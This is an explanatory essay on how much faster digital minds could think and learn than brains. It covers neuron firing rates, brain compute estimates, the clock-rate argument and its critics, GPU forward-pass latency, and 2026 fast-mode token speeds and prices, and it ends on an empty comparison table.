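# How much faster digital minds can run and learn than biological brains

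## What "faster than a brain" can mean

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, either a software copy of a particular human brain, usually called an upload, or an artificial intelligence built from scratch. People have long claimed that digital minds could think and learn much faster than humans because electronic parts work much faster than living cells. How much faster depends a great deal on what one times.

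The claim goes back at least to 1985, when the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what later writers called a "speed explosion". *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) retells the scenario. Researchers who run as software design a faster computer, move onto it, and finish the next design sooner. The cycles get shorter until they are limited by something that does not speed up, such as the time it takes to build the machines. Sotala puts speed near the top of his list of advantages, and he points out that even a mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time each year.

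In 2009, answering a question from the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the usual name for a mind with this advantage, "speed superintelligence". Pablo's encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Speed superintelligence*, defines it as a system that matches the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works far faster. Bostrom distinguished this from a collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together, and from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice.

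A system has to meet both halves of that definition. A pocket calculator is very fast but doesn't qualify, and neither does a small network that gives quick, bad answers. Any comparison of speed therefore also has to account for how large and capable the faster system is.

### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell with a body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), describes how a neuron produces these signals. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps.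 This jump is called a spike, and a neuron that produces one has fired.

The spike travels down the axon to its branching ends, where it lets in calcium. The calcium can make small sacs release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into the narrow gap between the axon and the next neuron. The neurotransmitter drifts across the gap and binds to receptors, which opens channels that move the next neuron's voltage a little up or down. The whole junction is called a synapse, and its weight is the expected size of that voltage change. Weights change with the past activity of both neurons, and much of what a brain learns is probably stored in those changes.

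For half a century, the standard figure for the number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion. According to IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have*, a textbook author had just published a book with that number as its title when a postdoc asked where the evidence was. The lab searched the literature and found no sound experiment behind the number, only estimates from 75 to 125 billion. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) describes how a new counting method reopened a question that most people thought was settled. The figure now in common use is 86 billion, from a 2009 count of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion in adult men, though the subtitle of *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) still asks whether we know the number.

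An error of 10% in the neuron count hardly matters for questions of speed. The synapse count is less certain, because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) to 10¹⁵.

Average firing rates are lower than many older estimates assumed. Recordings in living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, giving most weight to limits on the brain's energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

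One type of human neuron, tested in slices of cortex, averaged up to 338 spikes a second and briefly reached 453. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) uses a round maximum of 1,000. The fastest neurons fire a thousand or more times as often as the average one, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on which rate it uses.

Cannell also puts the top speed of a signal along an axon at about 100 metres a second. At that speed, a signal travels ten centimetres, roughly the width of a brain, in a millisecond.

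The brain does all this on 10 to 20 watts. Carlsmith uses 20, and so does *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), which relies on metabolic measurements. Cannell uses 10, probably because his essay rounds to powers of ten and not because he disputes the measurements. The choice between 10 and 20 changes any estimate of the brain's energy per operation by a factor of two.

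The last of the brain's figures is an estimate of the computing power needed to match it, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is, say, an addition or multiplication of numbers held in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. His main method estimates the operations needed to model the spikes arriving at synapses. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second. In the simplest model, a spike adds a weight to a voltage, which takes one operation. Richer models need more (one author allows 40 operations for the way a synapse's response rises and fades over 20 milliseconds), and so does learning, so Carlsmith's range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that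 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

Carlsmith also compared the brain with an image-recognition network. People can recognise ten pictures a second, and a network that needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture would use 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at that rate. To scale this up to a whole-brain figure well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, he would have to assume that the network uses only a thousandth of the computation needed to model about 1% of the primary visual cortex, which holds roughly 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. He takes this as weak evidence that his range isn't far too low. Physics also sets a rough upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer running at that minimum on 20 watts could reach about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

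Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, on the idealised assumption that memory and communication inside the machine never slow the arithmetic. People often quote this figure as the brain's "equivalent", a reading Carlsmith avoids. Copying a brain in detail could take far more computation. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for the behaviour of single molecules.

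### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network resembles a biological one only in outline. It consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that play roughly the role of synaptic weights. The computer multiplies an incoming value by a parameter and adds the result to a running sum. If one parameter stands for one synapse, a brain-sized network has 100 trillion parameters, using a low estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

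The sums are arranged in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and each forward pass predicts the next token. To write an answer, the computer picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A thousand-token answer therefore ordinarily takes a thousand passes, one after another.

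In training, by contrast, the text already exists, so the computer can process many passages at the same time, in a group called a batch. It compares the network's predictions with the tokens that really came next, works backward through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and then changes all the parameters slightly. That completes one training step. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) typically used batches of about half a million tokens and trained for 250,000 steps.

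The same paper gives a simple rule for the cost. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. Hence:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest model in the study has 1.5 billion parameters. Training it for 250,000 steps of half a million tokens each takes about 130 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A machine running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need two weeks.

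The rule is approximate because Kaplan and colleagues leave out the tables that translate tokens into numbers, along with computation that grows with the length of the passage and is small for most large models. What gets counted matters most in small networks. In those of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the tables hold between 15% and 67% of all parameters. That paper and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) still use the rule. It gives an amount of work, but it doesn't give how many chips can share that work or how long they will take.

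### Four measures of speed

Baking makes the distinctions easier to see. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's post on Bostrom's book, notes that one baker can beat another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Suppose a factory has mixers that spin ten times faster than a home cook's and makes 10,000 cakes a day, but each cake takes three hours. The home cook makes one cake a day, in 90 minutes. The factory mixes faster and produces far more cakes, but the cook finishes a single cake in half the time.

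One measure of speed is the **switching rate** of a system's parts, which is how often a circuit switches or a neuron fires. It is the easiest measure to look up but the furthest from anything a mind does, because a thought takes many of these events in sequence.

**Serial speed** is how quickly steps can follow one another when each needs the result of the last. A step could be a stage in a person's reasoning or a forward pass through a network. This measure is closest to Sotala's picture of a faster mind, in which twice the serial power might mean living through two seconds for every one of ours.

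The 10,000 cakes a day are **throughput**, the total work done per second across everything that runs in parallel. People easily mistake it for speed because, as Olin-Ammentorp explains, data centres run language models economically by batching the queries of a dozen or more users into a single stream of computation, so the machine's total output is much larger than what any one user sees. Likewise, a processor that draws hundreds of watts looks less wasteful beside a brain once we divide the power each uses by the work it does.

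"Faster" can also refer to the **calendar time needed to learn**. During training, a network processes the examples in a batch in parallel, but each training step has to wait for the one before it. Processing more examples at once lets a network get through centuries' worth of reading in a few weeks, even though it doesn't make the individual steps any shorter.

Extra hardware increases these at very different rates. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, under which *n* processors speed up a job by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel. If 90% of the job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it slightly less than ten times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. It is easier to replace many slow systems with one fast one. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a single fast system can match many slow ones by doing their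 jobs in turn, but notes that the larger group may bring a variety of knowledge and approaches that one mind lacks.

People often use additional processors to solve a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that a digital mind might also use more parallel power this way, holding more in mind at once and following more trains of thought without thinking any faster.

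## The processor clock set against the neuron's firing rate

The best-known argument for fast digital minds compares how often processors and neurons switch. Every modern processor has a clock, a signal that rises and falls at a fixed rate, and its circuits advance one step at each tick. The chips that run AI tick between one and two billion times a second. Neurons fire far less often, so dividing the clock rate by the firing rate usually gives a ratio in the millions. People often take this ratio for how much faster a machine can think than a brain.

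### Choosing the two rates

One hertz (Hz) is one event per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion events per second. The table shows two typical clock rates divided by three firing rates.

| Clock rate | Neuron at 1 Hz | Neuron at 200 Hz | Neuron at 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 1 billion | 5 million | 1 million |
| 2 GHz | 2 billion | 10 million | 2 million |

The largest answer is 2,000 times the smallest, and nearly all of the difference comes from which firing rate is used for the neuron. Neurons in a brain fire roughly once per second on average, but this is the wrong figure for serial speed, because a neuron that fires once a second may still respond to an incoming signal within milliseconds. Its average rate mostly reflects how active it is. The maximum rate is closer to how soon one step can follow another, which is what a clock measures. Using the maximum gives a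 ratio of one or two million.

People also compare the speeds at which signals travel, and this ratio varies much less than the ratio of clock speed to firing rate. A fast axon carries a signal at about 100 metres a second. Signals in wires and optical fibres travel at somewhere between half the speed of light and the full speed, or 150 to 300 million metres a second, which is 1.5 to 3 million times faster. But a computer can be much bigger than a brain, so its signals may have further to go. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain. At 200 million metres a second, a signal crosses a 100-metre data centre in half a microsecond, which is only 2,000 times sooner even though it travels two million times faster.

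### What people have inferred from the ratio

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom compares a peak firing rate of 200 Hz for neurons with a clock speed of about 2 GHz for a microprocessor, roughly ten million times faster. He infers that anything a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel. Many useful algorithms can't be split up that way, and Bostrom expects a mind with fast sequential processing to have an advantage at them. He doesn't claim in this passage that a machine would think ten million times faster. The summary in *Superintelligence 5* also applies that figure to the components.

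Bostrom used the gap in signal speed to compare how large brains and electronic systems can be. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a system and back in under 10 milliseconds, a brain with signals moving at 120 metres a second can't be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of a ball 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet under the same limit.

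Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn a bolder conclusion in 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, he wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors (the electronic switches on a chip), send signals at less than a millionth the speed of light, and give off about a million times the minimum heat for a one-bit operation. He concluded from this that physics should allow someone to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking or cooling it. He also thought that in practice machines' serial thinking might be thousands or millions of times faster "right from the beginning", and he pointed out that a 2 GHz processor can do about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week.

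One of the essay's first commenters objected to comparing spikes with clock ticks, arguing that a processor is that fast only when what it needs fits in the couple of megabytes of memory next to its circuits, whereas a neuron always has its memory in place.

Yudkowsky made the argument again, with a safety margin, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares. The book compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with "unusually fast neurons" that spike a hundred times a second. It then allows 1,000 transistor operations for the work of each spike and concludes that a machine could still do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. With a 1 GHz clock, the arithmetic is:

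1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

A hundred spikes a second is low for an unusually fast neuron, because researchers have recorded human neurons briefly firing at 453. At that rate the same calculation gives about 2,200, and at a rounded maximum of 1,000 Hz it gives 1,000. These corrections reduce the claimed speed advantage but don't eliminate it.

The estimate depends more on the allowance of 1,000 operations. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, explains that figure. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a naive model in which each neuron is either firing or not. A large set of transistors records which neurons are firing, and hard-wired circuits work out which will fire next. This device would run at transistor speed, but they grant that it probably couldn't do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in shape and strength, and that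 it couldn't learn, because its rules are fixed. They therefore assume that the transistors representing a spike must change 1,000 times in series for each spike. They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in a row, provided that engineers build as much of it as possible into the circuits.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on whether a thousand clock cycles cover one thought or one spike. An earlier version of the argument, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, describes a hypothetical brain-like mind in special-purpose circuits and allows about a thousand cycles for each thought. This gives a speed-up of a million, so the mind would live through a year every thirty seconds. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the same number of cycles for each spike and get a speed-up a hundred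 times smaller.

### The delays inside a graphics chip

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil examines how long one GPU, Nvidia's A100, takes to do each operation a language model requires. Erdil accepts that the clock speed is real but argues that a single tick, about a nanosecond, is too short for any useful computation.

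Before the chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them. Reading from even the nearest cache, a small memory on the chip for data it will soon need, takes about 30 cycles. The chip must also start the program that does the multiplying. Because of these delays, any matrix multiplication (the operation that applies a whole layer's parameters at once) takes at least about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication that short leaves most of the chip idle. To get close to its advertised number of operations per second, the chip needs much larger matrices, and each multiplication then takes at least 100 microseconds.

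| Event on an A100 | Time | Clock cycles at 1.41 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of the clock | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Read from the nearest cache | about 21 nanoseconds | about 30 |
| Read from the second cache | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Shortest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | 100 microseconds | about 140,000 |
| 200 efficient multiplications in a row | 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

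The last row is a forward pass. Erdil assumes a model with 100 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer that have to happen in order. This is a favourable case, because he assumes that engineers have rearranged each layer so that the part that relates tokens to one another runs alongside the rest, instead of before it as in the standard design. That roughly halves the number of sequential steps. At 20 milliseconds a pass, the model can write 50 tokens a second. Serving many users at once raises the chip's throughput but not this rate.

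A language model takes about ten million times as long to generate one token as its processor takes to complete one clock cycle. That ratio is about as large as the one Bostrom found between a processor's clock speed and a neuron's firing rate.

The minimum time for a forward pass depends on how much hardware and efficiency the owner will give up for speed. Erdil overstates the limit when he writes that a pass "cannot occur faster" than about 20 milliseconds, because he assumes the owner wants to use the chip efficiently. Two hundred matrix multiplications at the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. A large model couldn't reach that speed on one A100, because its matrices are too big to multiply in 4.5 microseconds. Jacob Steinhardt, who accounts for trading hardware and efficiency for speed, gives a good deal faster estimate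 than Erdil's.

Erdil proposes comparing throughput. He estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts and that Nvidia's H100 chip does about the same on 700 watts. A forward pass of the large models of early 2024 probably took 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP, so a computer with the brain's capacity could run them at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that those models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He would start to call AI as a whole faster once all the world's AI systems together did far more than 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, his estimate for eight billion brains.

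Throughput is different from how fast a single mind thinks. Erdil's better argument for counting operations is about quality. A model with fewer layers writes faster but worse, so comparing the speeds of two systems is of little use unless they can do the same task. When a commenter claimed that AI does every task it can do at all far faster than people, Erdil replied that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think.

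### A circuit for every connection

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that each synapse in the brain is its own piece of hardware, whereas a GPU shares its hardware across operations. The whole brain runs at about 1 kilohertz. Someone could build a computer on the same plan, with a separate multiply-and-add unit for each parameter.

The engineer estimated that an H100 running at 1.755 GHz has 563,818 such units. A model with 175 billion parameters would therefore need 310,384 times as much silicon as one H100, but it could run one or two million times faster than the brain. If each chip's worth of silicon drew the usual 700 watts, the machine would need about 217 megawatts.

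Erdil objected that light is too slow for a machine that large. He imagined a single chip with 10¹⁵ units, one for each synapse on a high estimate. The chip would cover about 2 square kilometres. If a signal has to cross a kilometre between ticks, the clock can run at no more than about 300 kilohertz, only 300 times the brain's rate. With 10¹⁴ units, the same reasoning gives about 950 kilohertz.

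The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. Optical links would join thousands of chips, each with its own fast clock, and each cluster of chips would compute one layer. Erdil replied that each token would still be delayed in much the same way, since a signal has to travel from layer to layer. Erdil is right, but the delay then depends on the length of the path through the layers, which a designer can keep short.

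The engineer also tried the idea on a human reaction. If about 187 milliseconds of it pass in the brain, at a millisecond per step, there is time for 187 layers of neurons in a row. The example makes it possible to write down what the clock ratio leaves out:

speed-up = (clock rate ÷ firing rate) × (neural steps per task ÷ clock cycles per task)

For the special-purpose machine, the engineer allowed ten cycles per layer, or 1,870 in all, which gives a speed-up of about 175,000 at the H100's clock rate. Ten cycles is optimistic, because adding a thousand products in pairs takes ten rounds by itself, but even a hundred cycles per layer would leave a speed-up of more than 17,000. Erdil's A100 needs 28 million cycles for a forward pass, and if one pass did the work of one reaction, the speed-up would be about nine. The clock ratio is well over a million in both cases.

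The engineer didn't expect anyone to build this machine soon, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and power.

### The dispute over the 2025 book

The argument resumed when critics called the book's passage an "egregious error" and "utterly false". In *Max Harms's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Harms asked what was wrong with it. He agreed that a more complicated synapse would need more operations, which would take a machine of fixed size longer. But he argued that a bigger machine needn't be slower if the extra operations can run in parallel.

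One critic replied that 1,000 transistor operations per spike was far too few and that the real number might be in the billions. A defender of the passage answered that the 1,000 operations happen in sequence, and that each can involve any number of transistors. A multiplication takes around eight cycles, so 1,000 cycles are enough for more than a hundred multiplications in a row.

Another participant treated 7,000 neurons as a 7,000-by-7,000 matrix and calculated that an H100 would need a million cycles for a single round of spikes. That calculation is wrong because it counts the operations needed to multiply two such matrices, about 700 billion. A round of spikes multiplies one matrix by a list of 7,000 numbers, which takes about 100 million operations.

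The critic who had called the argument "utterly false" withdrew the objection. Another critic, who had suggested billions of operations, accepted that a large enough cluster might have a much higher serial speed, but doubted that this would be enough for an AI to outwit human society.

I think Harms and the defenders are right about how fast hardware could run, and Erdil is right about the machines people use. The book's phrase "modern hardware" doesn't distinguish between them. Today's transistors are fast enough for its claim, but nobody has assembled them into the machine it requires. *LLMs can be faster* makes the defensible claim that no law of nature limits thought to human speed. The ratio of clock rate to firing rate supports that claim, but calculating an actual speed also requires knowing how many cycles the machine spends on each step. On a GPU, that number is in the thousands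 or millions because a few hundred thousand multipliers have to serve billions of parameters.

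## A language model writing one token at a time

A language model's serial speed is easy to measure as the number of tokens one user receives per second. By one estimate, GPT-4 in early 2023 wrote about as fast as a person thinks in words, and leading models in 2026 write six to eight times faster than that, or up to 90 times faster for some customers of a special service.

### How short a pass can be

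In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked how quickly a model could finish one forward pass with as many graphics chips as needed. He treats the pass as a chain of matrix multiplications, usually two per layer, with some operations in between that take little compute. Each multiplication needs the result of the one before, so extra chips can't shorten the chain, but they can speed up each multiplication because each chip can work on a different square block of the matrix.

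Steinhardt starts with a small example: 16 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, on a single A100 chip. To process one input, the chip spends 330 microseconds reading the matrices from memory and only 1.6 microseconds multiplying, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. If it processes 256 inputs together, it still reads each matrix only once, but the multiplying takes 400 microseconds. This keeps the circuits fully busy, and each user waits only slightly longer than before. Spreading each matrix over four chips then cuts the time per matrix from 25 microseconds to about 6.

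Cutting the matrices into smaller blocks keeps helping until the chips spend longer fetching data than multiplying. That limit gives Steinhardt's formula:

time for one pass ∝ L × R³ ÷ C

Here L is the number of multiplications in the chain, and C is the number of operations one chip can do per second. R is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte, which equals C divided by the chip's bandwidth in bytes per second. The chip stays busy only if the block has roughly R numbers on each side and the batch has roughly R inputs. Multiplying that block by that batch takes about R³ operations, or R³/C seconds. The formula doesn't include the network's width, because a wider network needs more chips but no more time.

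An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second and read about 2 trillion bytes a second, so R is about 156 and R³ ÷ C is about 12 nanoseconds. The full calculation multiplies this by 2 × 3³ = 54, which gives about 0.7 microseconds. The 3³ is there because the chip must also read inputs and write outputs, so the block and the batch have to be three times larger in each dimension. The 2 is there because each step needs both a multiplication and an addition. Links between machines are slower than memory and raise the time to 1.2 microseconds.

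Steinhardt then assumes that chips reach only 30% to 50% of their full rate, allows for about 1.5 microseconds of delay, and gets 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so one pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. Steinhardt compares this with the 250 milliseconds a person takes to read a word. Since a word averages about one and a third tokens, the model would write words about 270 times faster than a person reads them.

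Erdil estimates 20 milliseconds for the same chip, because he gives each multiplication to a single chip and makes the multiplication large enough to use that chip efficiently. Steinhardt spreads each multiplication over 512 to 2,048 chips, so each chip finishes its small part in a few microseconds.

Erdil's figures suggest that Steinhardt is too optimistic about efficiency. Even the smallest multiplication on an A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds, nearly all the time Steinhardt allows for one. If only 1.2 microseconds of that is useful work, the chips are busy about a quarter of the time. The pass could still take 0.7 milliseconds, but it would cost more than he assumed.

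The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. Every user's text is different, so the chip can't share this work across a batch as it shares the matrices. Steinhardt treated attention as minor because he assumed texts of about 2,000 tokens, for which the matrices take 6 to 12 times as much work. By his count, the two take equal work at roughly 12,000 to 25,000 tokens, and some current models accept a million.

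### The price of a faster pass

Owners can make the model run faster if they accept less efficient use of each chip. Suppose an owner shrinks the blocks by a factor of *k* on each side and the batch by the same factor. Each chip then has *k*³ times less arithmetic to do, but works *k* times less efficiently because it spends more of its time waiting for data. The pass therefore becomes *k*² times faster, and each token costs *k* times as much.

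If a service writes 50 tokens a second for each user and *k* is 3, the blocks are a third as long and a third as wide, so the network needs nine times as many chips. The system also serves a third as many users, so each chip does a twenty-seventh of the arithmetic. Each chip runs at a third of the efficiency and therefore finishes in a ninth of the time, which gives each user 450 tokens a second. In total, the system writes three times as many tokens as before on nine times the hardware, so each token costs three times as much.

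Network delays limit the speed-up because they don't shrink with the blocks. Steinhardt's A100 cluster is already close to that limit. With *k* = 3, the work per multiplication falls from 1.2 microseconds to 0.13, but the 1.5 microseconds of delay remains. The total time therefore falls from 2.7 microseconds to about 1.6, a speed-up of about 1.7 for three times the cost. The *k*² rule is a good guide for an owner who starts from a slow, efficient service, but it overestimates the speed-up for a cluster that is already fast.

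An efficient pass takes longer on a newer chip if the chip's arithmetic has improved much more than its bandwidth, because R rises. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, calculates that the H100 is about twelve times slower than the A100 on this measure. That exaggerates the difference, because he assumes the H100 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second, which it reaches only by using less precise numbers or other shortcuts. The H100 is still slower on this measure, though, so an owner of H100s has to leave more of their arithmetic unused to get the same speed.

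### The human pace

To compare models with people, Steinhardt estimated how fast people process words. People speak about 160 words a minute, read about 300, and can follow speech at perhaps 400. A 2016 study by Korba found that they think in fragments at about 380 words a minute. Steinhardt used Korba's figure because most of the others are close to it. It equals about 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 a second.

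Korba's study also supports a much higher figure of about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second, which comes from spelling out the fragments as full sentences. Models mostly write in full sentences, so it isn't obvious which figure is the fairer comparison. A model that writes 60 tokens a second is seven times faster than a person by the lower figure, but about a third slower by the higher one.

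Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measure human speed in bits per second. They estimate how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, and take the logarithm to base 2. An expert typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. Each letter of English carries about one bit, because readers can often guess what comes next, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

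People take in information at a similar pace. A record holder in memory sports studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and then recalled its order. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so this is roughly 18 bits a second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits a second.

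If a token is three quarters of a five-letter word, it carries about four bits by the measure used for the typist. A model that writes 60 tokens a second then produces more than 200 bits a second, over twenty times as many as the typist. These rates measure only output, which can be tiny even when it takes a lot of thought. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 moves produces five bits. Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person's behaviour, and they don't know why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce so little.

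### Ordinary services and paid fast modes

In April 2023, Steinhardt and a colleague timed several models by asking them to count upward from one. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the rate Steinhardt had chosen for humans. They also ran Pythia, an open family of models, on one A100 GPU. The 12-billion-parameter model wrote 30 tokens a second, and the 70-million-parameter model wrote 530. Within this family, a tenfold increase in size made a model about four times slower.

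Ordinary speeds for leading models have since risen roughly sevenfold. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives 68.2 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a paid service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard rate, which implies a standard rate of about 54. Neither company publishes its model's parameter count. If each token takes one pass, a pass at these ordinary speeds takes 15 to 19 milliseconds, slightly less than Erdil's estimate of 20.

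In February 2026, Anthropic began selling a fast mode that ran Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times faster for six times the price, $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison 2026). By the *k*² rule, running a model 2.5 times faster should cost only about 1.6 times as much per token, and spending six times as much should make it 36 times faster. Anthropic later cut the premium. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* lists that model's prices as $25 at normal speed and $50 at 2.5 times the speed, which is much closer to the rule.

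These prices also depend on profit margins and on how many chips the company can spare. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for users of its coding tool, describes the faster setting as the same model configured to put speed ahead of cost efficiency. Steinhardt analysed this kind of tradeoff, although Anthropic doesn't explain how it speeds up the model. The guide lists fast output at $40 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for Claude Fable 5.2.

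OpenAI's faster service started in August 2026 as a preview for selected customers, without a published price. On 29 September the company extended it to its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reports speeds of up to 300 tokens a second in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or eight times the standard speed. The only individual plan that includes the faster service costs $500 a month.

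Exame's *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) reports a speed of 350 tokens a second and a price for software developers of six times the standard rate. Mynavi News instead reports the figure of six as the speed-up developers get, so one of the outlets may have misread the announcement. If Exame is right about the price, customers pay about twice what the *k*² rule predicts for an eightfold speed-up.

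### Chips built for speed

The August service ran on chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips, as other manufacturers do. According to Willison (2024), each processor is 57 times larger than an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, explains that a large model's parameters stay in this memory, spread over several wafers, and each token passes from one wafer to the next. This avoids the step that slows most GPUs down, fetching the parameters from separate memory chips for every token.

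Speeds on this hardware are most informative for open models, whose sizes are public. In August 2024, Cerebras ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at 1,800 tokens a second and the 70-billion version at 450. Later that year, it reported more than 2,000 for both and 969 for the 405-billion version. The 405-billion version's speed is about a millisecond a token, close to what Steinhardt calculated for a model a sixth the size. At two bytes per parameter, storing the largest version takes at least 19 wafers. SnipVote's *Qwen 3.8 27B available on Cerebras at 1500 tokens/s* (2026) lists a newer model with 27 billion parameters.

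A company can also make a model faster by making it smaller. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI released on Cerebras chips in February 2026, writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras* describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so part of its speed comes from needing less computation per token. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of the hardware because OpenAI says it is the same model at both speeds.

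The startup Taalas has gone further and built a chip, the HC1, whose circuits contain the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, so it can run only that model. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports Taalas's figure of almost 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, or about 59 microseconds a token. The chip is a step toward the machine that the engineer proposed to Erdil, which would have a separate circuit for each connection.

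CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the HC1 is about ten times faster than Cerebras's chip and uses a tenth of the power. The HC1's owner can adjust the model slightly by adding small sets of extra parameters, but has to get another chip to run a different model.

Eight billion parameters is small for a language model, and heise online calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulation in which several such chips run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at about 12,000 tokens a second, though nobody has yet shown this on real chips. At that speed, a model 84 times larger would lose less than a third of the HC1's speed.

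The table compares these speeds with both of Korba's rates for human thought.

| Model and service | Parameters | Tokens a second | Times 8.3 a second (fragments) | Times 93 a second (full sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
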